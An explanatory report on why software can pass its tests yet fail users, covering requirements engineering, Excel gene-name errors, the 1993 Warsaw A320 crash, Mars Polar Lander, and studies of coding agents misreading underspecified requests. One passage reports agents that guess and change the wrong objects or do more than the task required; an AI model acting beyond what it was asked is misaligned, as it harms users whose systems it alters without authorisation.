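# Why software can pass its tests and still fail what the user wanted

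## Meeting a specification and meeting a need

A program can meet its specification, pass every test, and still fail the person who wanted it. Software engineers have known about this problem for decades, and the field of requirements engineering deals with it by finding out what a system should achieve in the world and describing that well enough for someone to build it. The same problem now arises with coding agents, which are AI models that read, write and run code over many steps with little supervision. An agent may turn a few sentences into a large working program that nobody reads closely, so a misunderstanding of those sentences can affect much of the program before anyone notices.

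Microsoft Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, which suits most people who keep lists in spreadsheets but causes problems for geneticists, because some human genes have had symbols such as SEPT2 and MARCH1. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) describes how Excel by default turns these into "2-Sep" and "1-Mar", and turns the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 into the number 2.31E+13. Researchers had first reported the problem in 2004. A screen of 18 journals found such errors in 704 of 3,597 papers that came with gene lists in Excel, about a fifth, according to the later article *Gene name errors*. Excel makes the conversion silently, so a damaged entry can go unnoticed among thousands of rows. The date conversion itself worked, and a test of it would have passed. The committee that names human genes eventually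 planned new symbols that spreadsheets would not convert, SEPTIN1 for SEPT1 and MARCHF1 for MARCH1.

Explaining exactly what went wrong requires four terms. A *requirement* is a condition that the user wants to hold in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the geneticist, one requirement is that a published table names the genes that the laboratory studied. A *specification* describes what the software must do in terms of its inputs and outputs. For example, when a cell receives text that looks like a date, Excel must store and show it as a date. An *environment assumption* is a condition that must be true of the setting for software that meets the specification to satisfy the requirement. Excel's date conversion relies on the assumption that people who type something like a date mean a date, which is true in an accounts office but not in a genetics laboratory. The *program*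 is the code, running on a particular computer.

A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares its output with the expected output. The *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the output is correct, such as a stored answer, a formula, or a person looking at the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, treat telling correct from potentially incorrect behaviour as a problem in its own right, because without an automated oracle a person has to judge the output.

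### Two kinds of correctness

Engineers check software in two ways, verification and validation. The usual mnemonic for them goes back to a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. As the training firm Quality Improvement Consultants words it, an engineer doing verification asks "Am I building the product right?" and one doing validation asks "Am I building the right product?"

NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook distinguishes verification from validation by what the product is checked against. In verification, engineers show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the product complies with each "shall" statement in the approved requirements. In validation, they check it against the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the product. They run validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions to find out how well the product would serve typical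 users.

Software has *specification correctness* if it does what its specification calls for, and *product correctness* if it gives users what they need in the setting where they use it. Excel's date conversion has specification correctness, but it lacks product correctness in a genetics laboratory.

Published work does not use these terms consistently. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, an article from Microsoft Research on AI-written code, uses "specification correctness" for whether a specification captures what the user meant, which this report counts as a question of product correctness. Use of the word "requirement" varies even more. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, notes that many authors, and the 1998 IEEE standard on requirements, do not distinguish the requirements from the contents of the specification. NASA's "shall" statements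 are requirements of this written kind. Using one word for both makes it hard to say that software met all the requirements but did not do what people required of it.

### Jackson's relation between the world and the machine

During the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed the most useful account of how the two kinds of correctness connect. Zave recalls that they had planned to work on formal methods for requirements, but basic issues puzzled them, and they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had resolved those issues. Their first joint paper on the subject appeared in 1992, and the mature version, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", appeared in 1997. According to Zave, its lesson is that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

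Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, starts by separating the machine from its environment. The machine is a computer with the software that the developers will write. The environment is the part of the world that the machine will interact with, and in which people will observe and judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the motor, the shaft, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Jackson then distinguishes three descriptions:

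- R, the requirement, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- E, the environment assumptions, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- S, the specification, is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as the press of a button or the switching-on of a motor.

If the developers have done their work properly, the three stand in this relation:

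E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from what stands to its left. If the environment has the properties in E, and someone installs a machine in it that meets S, then R will hold. (Some writers use D, for domain knowledge, where Jackson uses E.) Jackson insists that the relation is an entailment and not the logical implication "if E and S, then R", which would itself be another claim about the environment. Entailment is stricter because R must follow from E and S alone. Any fact about the environment that the argument needs must therefore appear in E, where people can check it.

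R and S are wishes, while E is a claim of fact. Jackson uses the grammatical terms "optative" for the wishes and "indicative" for the claim. A programmer can make S true by writing code, but stating in E that drivers stop at red lights does not make them stop.

Jackson's lift shows the deduction at work. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where a passenger has pressed the button. The machine has no direct hold on the car. It can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. The rest has to come from facts about the lift:

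- With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The shaft keeps the car moving vertically from one floor to the next.
- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it.
- After the motor goes off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

For a car that has to go up, S can then be simple: set the direction to up, switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the right floor, and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and the car coasts for 8 inches, stopping a quarter of an inch below it. Each step in the reasoning from S to R depends on a fact about the lift. If wear in the machinery let the car coast for 14 inches, the software would send the same signals at the same moments, but the car would stop nearly six inches above the floor.

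S has to stay within the shared events and states because a programmer cannot make the machine respond to something that never reaches it as an input, or produce an effect to which none of its outputs leads. Jackson adds that it must be possible to show that a machine can meet S without relying on any property of the environment. Each clause of S should reduce to "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", or to a matching prohibition, where c depends only on the history of shared events and e is something the machine controls. A programmer can then build the controller from S alone, knowing nothing about lifts. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, makes the same distinction in terms of responsibility: the machine must satisfy a specification alone, whereas it generally satisfies a requirement jointly with other parts of the world.

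R usually concerns things further from the machine, because customers care about passengers and floors and have little interest in motor switches. Some requirements cannot be met by software alone. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to state precisely, but no program could do it without a change to the lift, because no input in an ordinary lift identifies individual passengers. Easterbrook points out that extra sensors can turn a fact that was private to the environment into one that the machine shares, though their cost and poor accuracy may outweigh the benefit.

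### The door that opens for a password

Easterbrook's own example is a building that should admit only authorised people. In Jackson's terms it looks like this:

- R: only authorised people enter the building.
- S: when someone enters a valid password, the computer unlocks the door.
- E: authorised people receive passwords, can remember them, and keep them secret.

Identity, authority and the act of walking through a doorway are all private to the environment. The computer receives only a string of characters from a keypad, so E has to connect the characters to the person. Suppose somebody walks in. The door must have been open to them, so somebody entered a valid password on the keypad. Only authorised people know a valid password, so the person is authorised and R holds.

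Writing the argument out this way also makes its gaps easier to see. S needs an "only", because a door that never locks would satisfy the current wording. E needs to rule out other ways in, as well as employees holding the door for strangers. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), does the same exercise for a park with a coin-operated turnstile. Its argument that nobody gets in without paying depends on a fence too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under.

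Suppose the software is flawless and an employee gives a password to a friend. The friend types it and the door opens. The computer has satisfied S, which could not have included a requirement about who was typing. The same event would pass if replayed as a test case. Yet an unauthorised person is inside the building, and searching the code will not reveal the fault because it is in E.

Easterbrook then moves the system from an office, where people are used to keeping passwords, to a care home for the elderly, where residents share passwords because they can never remember their own. The program and its specification are the same in both places. Product correctness therefore depends on the setting as well as the software, and success in the office is weak evidence that the system will succeed in the care home. The system may also change its own setting. For example, nobody in the building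 had a door password to share before the keypad was installed. Jackson stipulates that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is in operation, and warns that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

When the argument from E and S to R fails, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening the specification (S), strengthening the domain knowledge (E), or weakening the requirement (R). A designer could strengthen S by adding a fingerprint reader, which lets the machine check something close to identity. The managers could strengthen E by assuming more about how staff behave, but they would have to make that assumption true, say by training staff and checking on them. Otherwise the proof would be complete but the building would be no more secure. Or the owner could weaken R to require only keeping out strangers who have no friend on the staff.

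According to the slides, the relation is a guideline more than an exact model, because any description of the real world is an approximation. An accurate E might have to read "99.99% of drivers stop at a red light", which would establish only a probability of safety. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes evidence from the world.

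### Four questions, and the one that tests usually answer

Easterbrook breaks the question of whether a system serves its purpose into four. The right-hand column applies them to the door.

| Question | For the password door |
|---|---|
| Does the program, on its computer, meet S? | Does the lock open for valid passwords and for nothing else? |
| Do S and E together yield R? | If staff keep their passwords secret, does the lock keep strangers out? |
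| Did the developers find and understand all the relevant requirements? | Must people also be able to get out quickly in a fire? |
| Did they find and understand all the relevant facts? | Do staff in this building really keep their passwords secret? |

Specification correctness requires a yes only to the question in the top row, while product correctness depends on all four. Easterbrook counts the upper two rows as verification and the lower two as validation, but Godfrey and colleagues draw the line differently. They call E, S ⊢ R the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" and treat arguing for it as validation. Under either label, the argument from S and E to R needs its own check, because showing that a program meets S doesn't show that the argument holds.

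The questions also differ in how people can answer them. Checking a program against a precise specification is objective, and Easterbrook observes that engineers increasingly leave this to automated tests or formal proof. Checking whether S and E yield R could be just as objective, but only after someone has written down R and E with the same precision. That is hard and perhaps expensive, so people usually do this check by hand, if at all. Deciding whether the developers found all the requirements and all the facts takes judgement about the world, and two competent people may disagree.

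In an ordinary test of the door, the tester types a password from the valid list and checks that the bolt withdraws, then types a wrong one and checks that it stays put. The expected results come from S, so the tests can establish at most that the system agrees with S. Easterbrook gives the example of an aircraft's reverse-thrust controls. Even if testers had run every case, they would have checked only whether the program agreed with its specification. They would not have checked an assumption about wheels on a wet runway, which was false and contributed to a fatal crash in Warsaw in 1993.

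Such tests can just as easily miss a requirement that the specification leaves out. In December 2014 Facebook invited its users to make an illustrated review of their year, and showed each of them a sample. Meyer (2014), in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, describes opening the site and seeing the words "here's what your year looked like!" with a photograph of a daughter who had died that year. Meyer attributed this to "code that works in the overwhelming majority of cases" rather than to a deliberate assault. The feature had presumably passed its tests. To test for this case, someone would have had to think beforehand of users whose year had been terrible.

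Testing can go further than this and check whether a system meets users' needs in its operational environment. ASTQB's *Fundamentals of Testing*, study material for a software testing qualification, therefore calls it a common misconception that testing is entirely about verification. An *acceptance test*, for instance, checks whether delivered software meets the customer's requirements. It is distinctive because its oracle is someone who has the need, or can speak for those who do, and who judges the result under conditions like those in which the need arises. Lahiri argues that nothing can replace this oracle for deciding whether a specification captures what the user meant, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Consulting this oracle is also slow and expensive, which makes it impractical to repeat the test a thousand times overnight.

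Coding agents make the difference between the two oracles matter more. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes spec-driven development, in which a validated specification shapes the code, tests and documentation that an AI model generates. In this approach, all of these outputs then need checking against the behaviour the specification was meant to capture. The approach depends heavily on the specification being validated, because code and tests generated from a wrong specification can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

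### From a need to a product in use

Several steps separate a person's need from the product they receive, and something can be lost at each step. The need is a set of requirements, many of which the person has never put into words. The request that follows omits some of them altogether (these are *unstated requirements*). It is often also an *underspecified request*, which several behaviours would satisfy although the user wants only some of them. Lahiri gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer would keep a single 2 and another would drop both.

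The developer or agent fills the gaps with assumptions about the setting, such as who will type at the keypad and what they will do with their passwords. The tests then fix the right answer for a limited number of cases, as somebody understood them at the time, and the product is whatever passes. Use comes last, when the door is installed in a building where people forget their passwords or share them with friends. This is often the first point in the chain at which anyone can observe R itself.

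## What the request leaves out

A coding agent has to fill in whatever the user's request leaves out. If it fills in something the user did not want, all its later work can be competent and still solve the wrong problem. Rereading the request will not expose the mistake, because the unwanted program fits the wording as well as the wanted one.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of integers, decimal numbers and strings, but does not define "maximum" for such a mixture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a bug-free function that returns the largest number, but the user wanted the largest integer, which is what the exercise's tests expect. For a list holding 3, 7.5 and a word, the function returns 7.5 and the tests require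 3.

A wrong guess can do more damage when an agent can delete files and change live systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on routine operations tasks, varying how clearly the instruction identified the action and its target. For example, an agent might be told to remove "the old one" when several candidates fitted. The agents mostly guessed, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong object, did more than the task required, or both.

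### Four kinds of defective request

Requirements engineers usually classify defects by looking at the text. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) uses three of their categories: a description is ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it does not define a response to every input and situation that could arise. These categories miss requests that are clear and consistent but come from a user who is wrong about something. A classification that also considers what the user knows has four kinds:

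- *Omission*: the user has a requirement in mind and does not state it. ("Sort this matrix by the sum of its rows", from someone who wants ascending order.)
- *Ambiguity*: the user states the requirement in words that have several meanings. ("Find the maximum value", for a list of numbers and words.)
- *Mistaken request*: the user asks for something that would defeat the user's own purpose. ("Split the SQL text at every comma", when some quoted values in this database code contain commas.)
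- *Unnoticed need*: the user has not yet realised that a condition matters. ("Add a retry module to pay again", from a shop owner who does not know that most payments that time out have gone through, so that a retry charges the customer twice.)

The sorting request comes from *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), and the comma and payment cases come from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A user who left something out or worded it loosely can usually clear it up by answering a question, but the shop owner couldn't answer one, because the missing fact is in the payment records.

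Some kinds also do more harm than others. Richter and Papadakis ran models on rewritten versions of 378 MBPP exercises and kept the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on its first attempt 79.7% of the time with the original wording. That fell to 44.0% when the wording was ambiguous, 39.1% when it was incomplete, and 12.9% when it contradicted itself. A contradictory request is especially hard because the model has to work out which statement the user got wrong.

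Akli and colleagues tested smaller changes on ten models. Deleting a single constraint lowered the pass rate by up to 15.3%, and every model was affected. Vaguer vocabulary did moderate harm, while typing errors and broken formatting did almost none. The damage was smaller on competition problems, whose descriptions include numerical limits and worked examples. An exercise from another set shows how an example can help. The original asks for a number to be inserted between every two neighbouring elements of a list, but the defective version says only to insert it "into" the list. The description still shows that [1, 2, 3] with the number 4 should give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so a reader can work out where the number goes.

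### DevIntent and the intent violation rate

Those experiments counted failures against a full set of tests. A user who has only a few tests, all based on what the request mentions, may see no failure. In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often that happens. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of Python exercises each solved by one self-contained function. For each problem, they wrote a "gold" prompt that stated every constraint, then removed constraints by hand until only the core task remained. They gave the models this stripped prompt.

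They turned each constraint they removed into a *hidden test*, a grading test that the developer or agent cannot see while working. The hidden tests are C2, C3 and C4, though some problems have fewer. Another test, C1, covers only what the stripped prompt still states, so someone who knows nothing about the removed constraints should be able to pass it. In nine problems, C1 did not meet this standard at first, in some cases because it also tested a removed constraint. Running the reference solutions then exposed faulty tests in two more problems. Haing and colleagues corrected all 11, after which every reference solution passed every test.

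The *intent violation rate* (IVR) for a problem is

IVR = n_violating / n_stated passed

where n_stated passed is the number of solutions that pass the stated test, and n_violating is the number of those that fail at least one hidden test. If all five solutions to a problem pass C1 and two of them fail a hidden test, the IVR is 0.4. Solutions that fail C1 do not count, because the user would already know that something was wrong with them. The overall rate is the average across problems that have at least one solution passing C1. Each model wrote five solutions per problem.

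| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems counted | 47 | 46 |
| Problems where every passing solution violated intent | 25 | 27 |
| Problems where no passing solution did | 20 | 15 |

The confidence intervals overlap too much to rank the two models. But for both, passing the stated test was poor evidence that the code did everything the developer wanted.

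In one problem, the stripped prompt is "Return the unique elements in a list." The gold prompt adds that the values should be in ascending order. C1's input is [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], and its expected output is [-2, 4, 6]. This rules out one misreading, since a function that kept only the values occurring once would return [-2]. But the input is already in ascending order, so a function that keeps the first occurrence of each value passes without sorting. C2's input is [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3], and its expected output is [-2, 0, 3, 5], but that function returns [-2, 0, 5, 3]. Every solution that passed C1, from either model, failed C2.

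Another stripped prompt asks for the prime factors of an integer, and again the developer wants them in ascending order without saying so. Here all five solutions from both models passed every test. The usual way to factorise a number is to try dividing it by 2, then 3, and so on upwards, which finds the factors in ascending order. The request was just as incomplete as the one for unique elements, but the standard method happened to meet the unstated requirement. A programmer who chose a different method could have broken that requirement without contradicting the prompt.

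### The same guess every time

The IVR was either 0 or 1 for 45 of 47 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 42 of 46 with GPT-4.1. If each solution had violated intent independently with a probability of 54.5%, all five solutions would have violated it, or all five satisfied it, on only about 7% of problems. Each model seems to have a default reading of each request and to use it every time. The two models also share many of these defaults. On all 25 problems where Claude Sonnet 4.6 always violated the intent, GPT-4.1 always did too.

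A natural way to check whether a request is clear is to have a model answer it several times and compare the programs. Richter and Papadakis tested this method on three models. They generated ten programs per request, ran them on the same inputs, and treated programs with identical outputs as one interpretation. Defective wording made the programs disagree more on average, but on 50.3% to 73.0% of the defective MBPP exercises, all ten programs still behaved identically. The model had often settled on a wrong reading, on 23% to 55% of the defective exercises compared with 10% to 11% of the originals. The effect was weaker on HumanEval and absent on competition problems, and the defects were artificial. Disagreement among the programs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that the model interpreted the request correctly.

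More samples help less than one might expect. Suppose that k programs all behave alike. Then, with 95% confidence, the chance that the next one will behave differently is at most ε, where

k = log(0.05) / log(1 − ε), rounded up.

Getting ε down to 1% takes about 300 programs. DevIntent uses five, which leaves ε at about 45%. And ε concerns only what the model would write next, so even a thousand identical programs would not show that the user wanted that program.

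### Could anyone have guessed?

A careful programmer might think of some of DevIntent's hidden constraints, but not others. One stripped prompt asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter in a string and leaves other characters unchanged. The hidden constraint is that a string with no letters should be reversed, so that "1234" becomes "4321". Nobody could infer this, and it goes against the plain meaning of "unchanged". Another stripped prompt asks for a sorted copy of a list, with the hidden constraint that the order should be descending if the first and last elements add up to an even number. Both models violated both constraints every time, and so would almost any human programmer.

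*TestJack* (2026), which examines the tests in coding benchmarks, distinguishes implicit requirements, which the request calls for without spelling them out, from behaviour the request leaves open. A program that fails a check on behaviour left open is still "faithful to the prompt the agent actually saw", and the fault lies in the prompt. Telling the two apart is hard to automate. *TestJack* uses the models under evaluation as readers of the prompt, but acknowledges that they may all misread it in the same way, or may recognise a requirement and skip it because the tests give no credit for it.

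The IVR counts both cases as violations, so its value depends heavily on which constraints the researchers chose to remove. Forty-nine constraints like the string reversal would have produced a rate near 100%, and forty-nine like the order of prime factors would have produced a rate near zero. Haing and colleagues call the IVR a relative diagnostic, and 54.5% should not be read as the share of ordinary coding requests on which a model disappoints its user. They also note that a single annotator decided what each developer "intended". They say the models saw C1, but the prompt template in the paper's appendix contains only the stripped prompt, which leaves some doubt about the set-up.

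The stated test still fails as evidence of what the user wanted. Whether a constraint could have been guessed affects who is to blame, but the user who wanted the string reversed gets the wrong program either way, and C1 still passes.

### Which gaps models fill by themselves

A fairer assessment of guessing needs requirements that people might plausibly have. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 such requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Examples include mentioning visa rules to a traveller and opening an explanation of code with a summary. Some requirements came from prompts that developers had published, and the rest from an AI model that brainstormed possible failures or analysed the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers kept a brainstormed or error-based requirement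 only if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Short programs or an AI judge checked the outputs. A human reviewer checked a sample of 1,095 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 95.6% of them. The researchers counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met it.

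By that standard, the three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) guessed unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs. A warning about the weather, for example, matters only if the weather could spoil the trip. Models already met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' published prompts without being told, and only 14.3% of all the requirements in those prompts were conditional. Developers often specified what the models would have done anyway and left out the special cases where the models needed help.

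They may never notice, because developers usually find a missing requirement by looking at outputs until one seems wrong. The number of outputs they must inspect to have a probability p of finding it is

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

The three probabilities in the product are that the requirement applies to a given input, that the model then violates it, and that the developer notices. If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it in half of those cases, a developer who notices every violation needs to read about 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Few people read that many after each change to a prompt.

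A model that guesses an unstated requirement correctly may also stop doing so after an update. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20 points of accuracy in an update, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. An application's developers might have changed nothing themselves, and might have had no test for a property they had never written down. These models are no longer current, but the problem arises whenever a product relies on a model's defaults and someone replaces the model.

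### Why not state everything?

Users can state every requirement in the prompt, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy on the stated requirements fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

Part of the loss comes from conflicts between requirements. In about 11.4% of requirement pairs, stating one lowered accuracy on the other by more than five points. For instance, it is harder to make an explanation of code suit a beginner when it must also describe the code's error handling or the libraries it depends on. But conflicts did not explain some of the largest losses. GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points when the prompt grew from one requirement to 19.

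Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tested rules that cannot conflict with one another. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The number of instructions alone can therefore cause errors, at least in a small and now old model.

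Newer models have the same difficulty with longer lists. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules on matters such as word counts and forbidden words. Once the list reached 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all. That standard is severe, but it is the relevant one for a user who needs all 80. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect response less than 2% of the time.

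Yang and colleagues got better results by choosing which requirements to state. Their search procedure tried different subsets and scored the outputs against the full list, so that a prompt could leave out requirements the model met anyway. This raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. They also tried it on a coding agent, using a published set of 25 rules for building websites. The agent's code complied with 44.1% of the rules on average when the prompt included all of them, and with 47.4% when the prompt was less than a third as long. The gain is small, and the method requires a full list of requirements and a way to check each one, which many users don't have.

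### Opening instructions in real coding sessions

In all of these experiments, researchers decided what the request would leave out. In the paper that introduces the TiGanEval benchmark, Liu and colleagues looked at what real users leave out. They randomly sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sampled sessions averaged 17 user messages. Human annotators judged that in 56% of them, the opening instruction did not cover all the requirements that later proved necessary.

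For those incomplete sessions, the annotators also examined the later messages, setting aside replies such as "continue" and keeping the ones that added or changed a requirement. They judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of these later requirements before the user stated them, and that the other 48% had to come from the user. The inferences could draw on everything that had happened in the session up to that point, including test results and error messages from the agent's own work, so the 52% figure does not show how many requirements the agent could have worked out by studying the project at the start.

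With 100 sessions, the 56% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, so they may be more expert, or more willing to correct an agent, than other users. An incomplete first request isn't always a mistake. Some people prefer to start with a rough instruction and decide the details when they see a first version, and some change their minds. Baumann and colleagues classify users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of other sessions.

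In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it on about half of their prompts. Incomplete first requests did less harm than they could have because these users stayed to correct the agent. When a user hands over the task and returns only to see whether the tests pass, the agent's first guess at what the user wanted is likely to stand.

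## Wrong or missing facts about the setting

A clear request can still lead to harm if it rests on a mistake about the setting. Liu and colleagues give an example in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*. A shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The agent writes a working module that resends the payment whenever the payment company takes too long to answer.

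The trouble is in the shop's request logs. A timeout means only that no answer arrived. The logs show that the payment company has usually charged the card by then, and that only its reply has gone missing. A £40 order might go like this:

1. The shop sends the payment, and the payment company takes £40.
2. The reply gets lost, and the shop's server stops waiting.
3. The new module sends the payment again, and the payment company takes another £40.
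4. This time the reply arrives, and the shop marks the order as paid.

The owner sees that the checkout no longer fails, but the customer has been charged twice. The requirement (R) is that the shop charges each order exactly once, and the specification (S) is to send the payment again after a timeout. S meets R only under the environment assumption (E) that a payment which timed out did not go through, and E is false. A test could easily contain the same mistake, because programmers usually test a retry against a stand-in for the payment company. A programmer who thinks of timeouts as failed payments will write a stand-in that times out without charging anyone.

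An agent that read the logs could do better with the same instruction. It could make the shop check with the payment company whether the earlier attempt succeeded, or attach a unique code to each order so that the company can recognise a repeat. Neither is much harder to program than the plain retry. The agent only needs to know that a payment may have gone through even if the request timed out.

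### The aircraft that had landed

After touchdown, an airliner slows down with the help of spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Either could be disastrous in flight, so the Airbus A320's software keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground. No sensor detects that directly. The Polish Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out what the software used instead:

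- The spoilers could rise if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were under a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The wheel brakes had no lock of this kind, but they also worked only when the wheels on both sides were turning fast enough. The design therefore assumed that an aircraft on the runway soon puts its weight on both legs, as it does in an ordinary landing.

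On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt reached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they added 20 knots to their approach speed as the airline's manual advised. The pilot banked right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched first, 770 metres along the wet 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left shock absorber took another nine seconds to compress far enough to register. The aircraft covered 755 metres in that time.

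The pilot was already trying to brake, and the crew had set the reversers to full. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until the sensor on the left landing gear leg registered the touchdown, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds later. The aircraft then slid on the water, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. The Main Commission calculated that, at its average rate of slowing, the aircraft would have needed about 310 more metres to stop.

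The locks had worked as designed. A switch on the right leg registered the first contact with the runway, but the software required evidence from both sides of the aircraft, and the crew could not override it. Easterbrook's short account mentions only the wheels, but the shock absorbers mattered at least as much, since the reversers depended on them alone.

In the official finding, the cause was the crew's incorrect decisions, and the software was secondary. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10, although a cockpit display showed the wind and they could still have abandoned the landing. The finding also lists the aircraft's design and a gap in the operations manual as influences on their actions. The manual let pilots add 20 knots for windshear but gave no way to calculate how much more runway they would then need, though it had corrections for much smaller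 effects such as air pressure. The crew, like the software, therefore lacked a fact about landings of this kind. Among other things, the Main Commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override.

### The lander that had not

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was due to descend on its engines and switch them off on touchdown. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traced the probable cause to software that switched them off too early, as NASA's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* relates. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The failure would have gone like this:

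1. The legs spring open about a minute before the final stage of the descent. The jolt makes a sensor signal touchdown for somewhere between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row make it store the value "true" for that leg, and a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two.
3. The jolt dies away and the sensor reads correctly again, but no line of code clears the stored value.
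4. At 40 metres above the surface, the software checks for faulty sensors by looking at their latest readings. These are now correct, so the sensor passes as healthy.
5. The software may now act on a touchdown. It has a healthy sensor and a stored "true", so it shuts down the engines. The lander falls the rest of the way and hits the ground at about 20 metres per second.

The failed assumption was that two consecutive touchdown readings from a healthy sensor mean the lander is standing on Mars. The engineers corrected the software for the next lander by adding one line that resets the stored value.

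Somebody had foreseen the danger, and the requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited any use of the touchdown readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later raised to 40. But the engineers left this requirement out of the software specification. The programmers therefore had no instruction to discard early readings, and the testers, who worked from the same specification, had no reason to check that the software did so. The original requirement might not have been enough anyway, because it did not mention false signals or explain what it was meant to prevent.

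Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions, so another requirement was to start reading the sensors well before landing. This was sensible, but on this spacecraft it meant that the software was already reading them when the legs sprang open.

The project also had evidence of the false signals, which appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without discussing the signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. In June 1998, a team opened the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors had been miswired because of a faulty drawing, so no signal could get through. The technicians fixed the wiring, pushed up on the footpads by hand and got a touchdown signal, but they did not open the legs again. Engineers had also gained confidence from a test in which the software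 correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on, although the case that mattered was an intermittent signal.

A test engineer working on the next lander found the fault by accident. During a test, the engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

No one can confirm this explanation because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board had little doubt about it, though, because two tests of the next lander's legs, at temperatures like those on Mars, each produced at least one false signal long enough to stop the engines. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board still considered other causes plausible, including a loss of control and a surface too rough for the lander's design.

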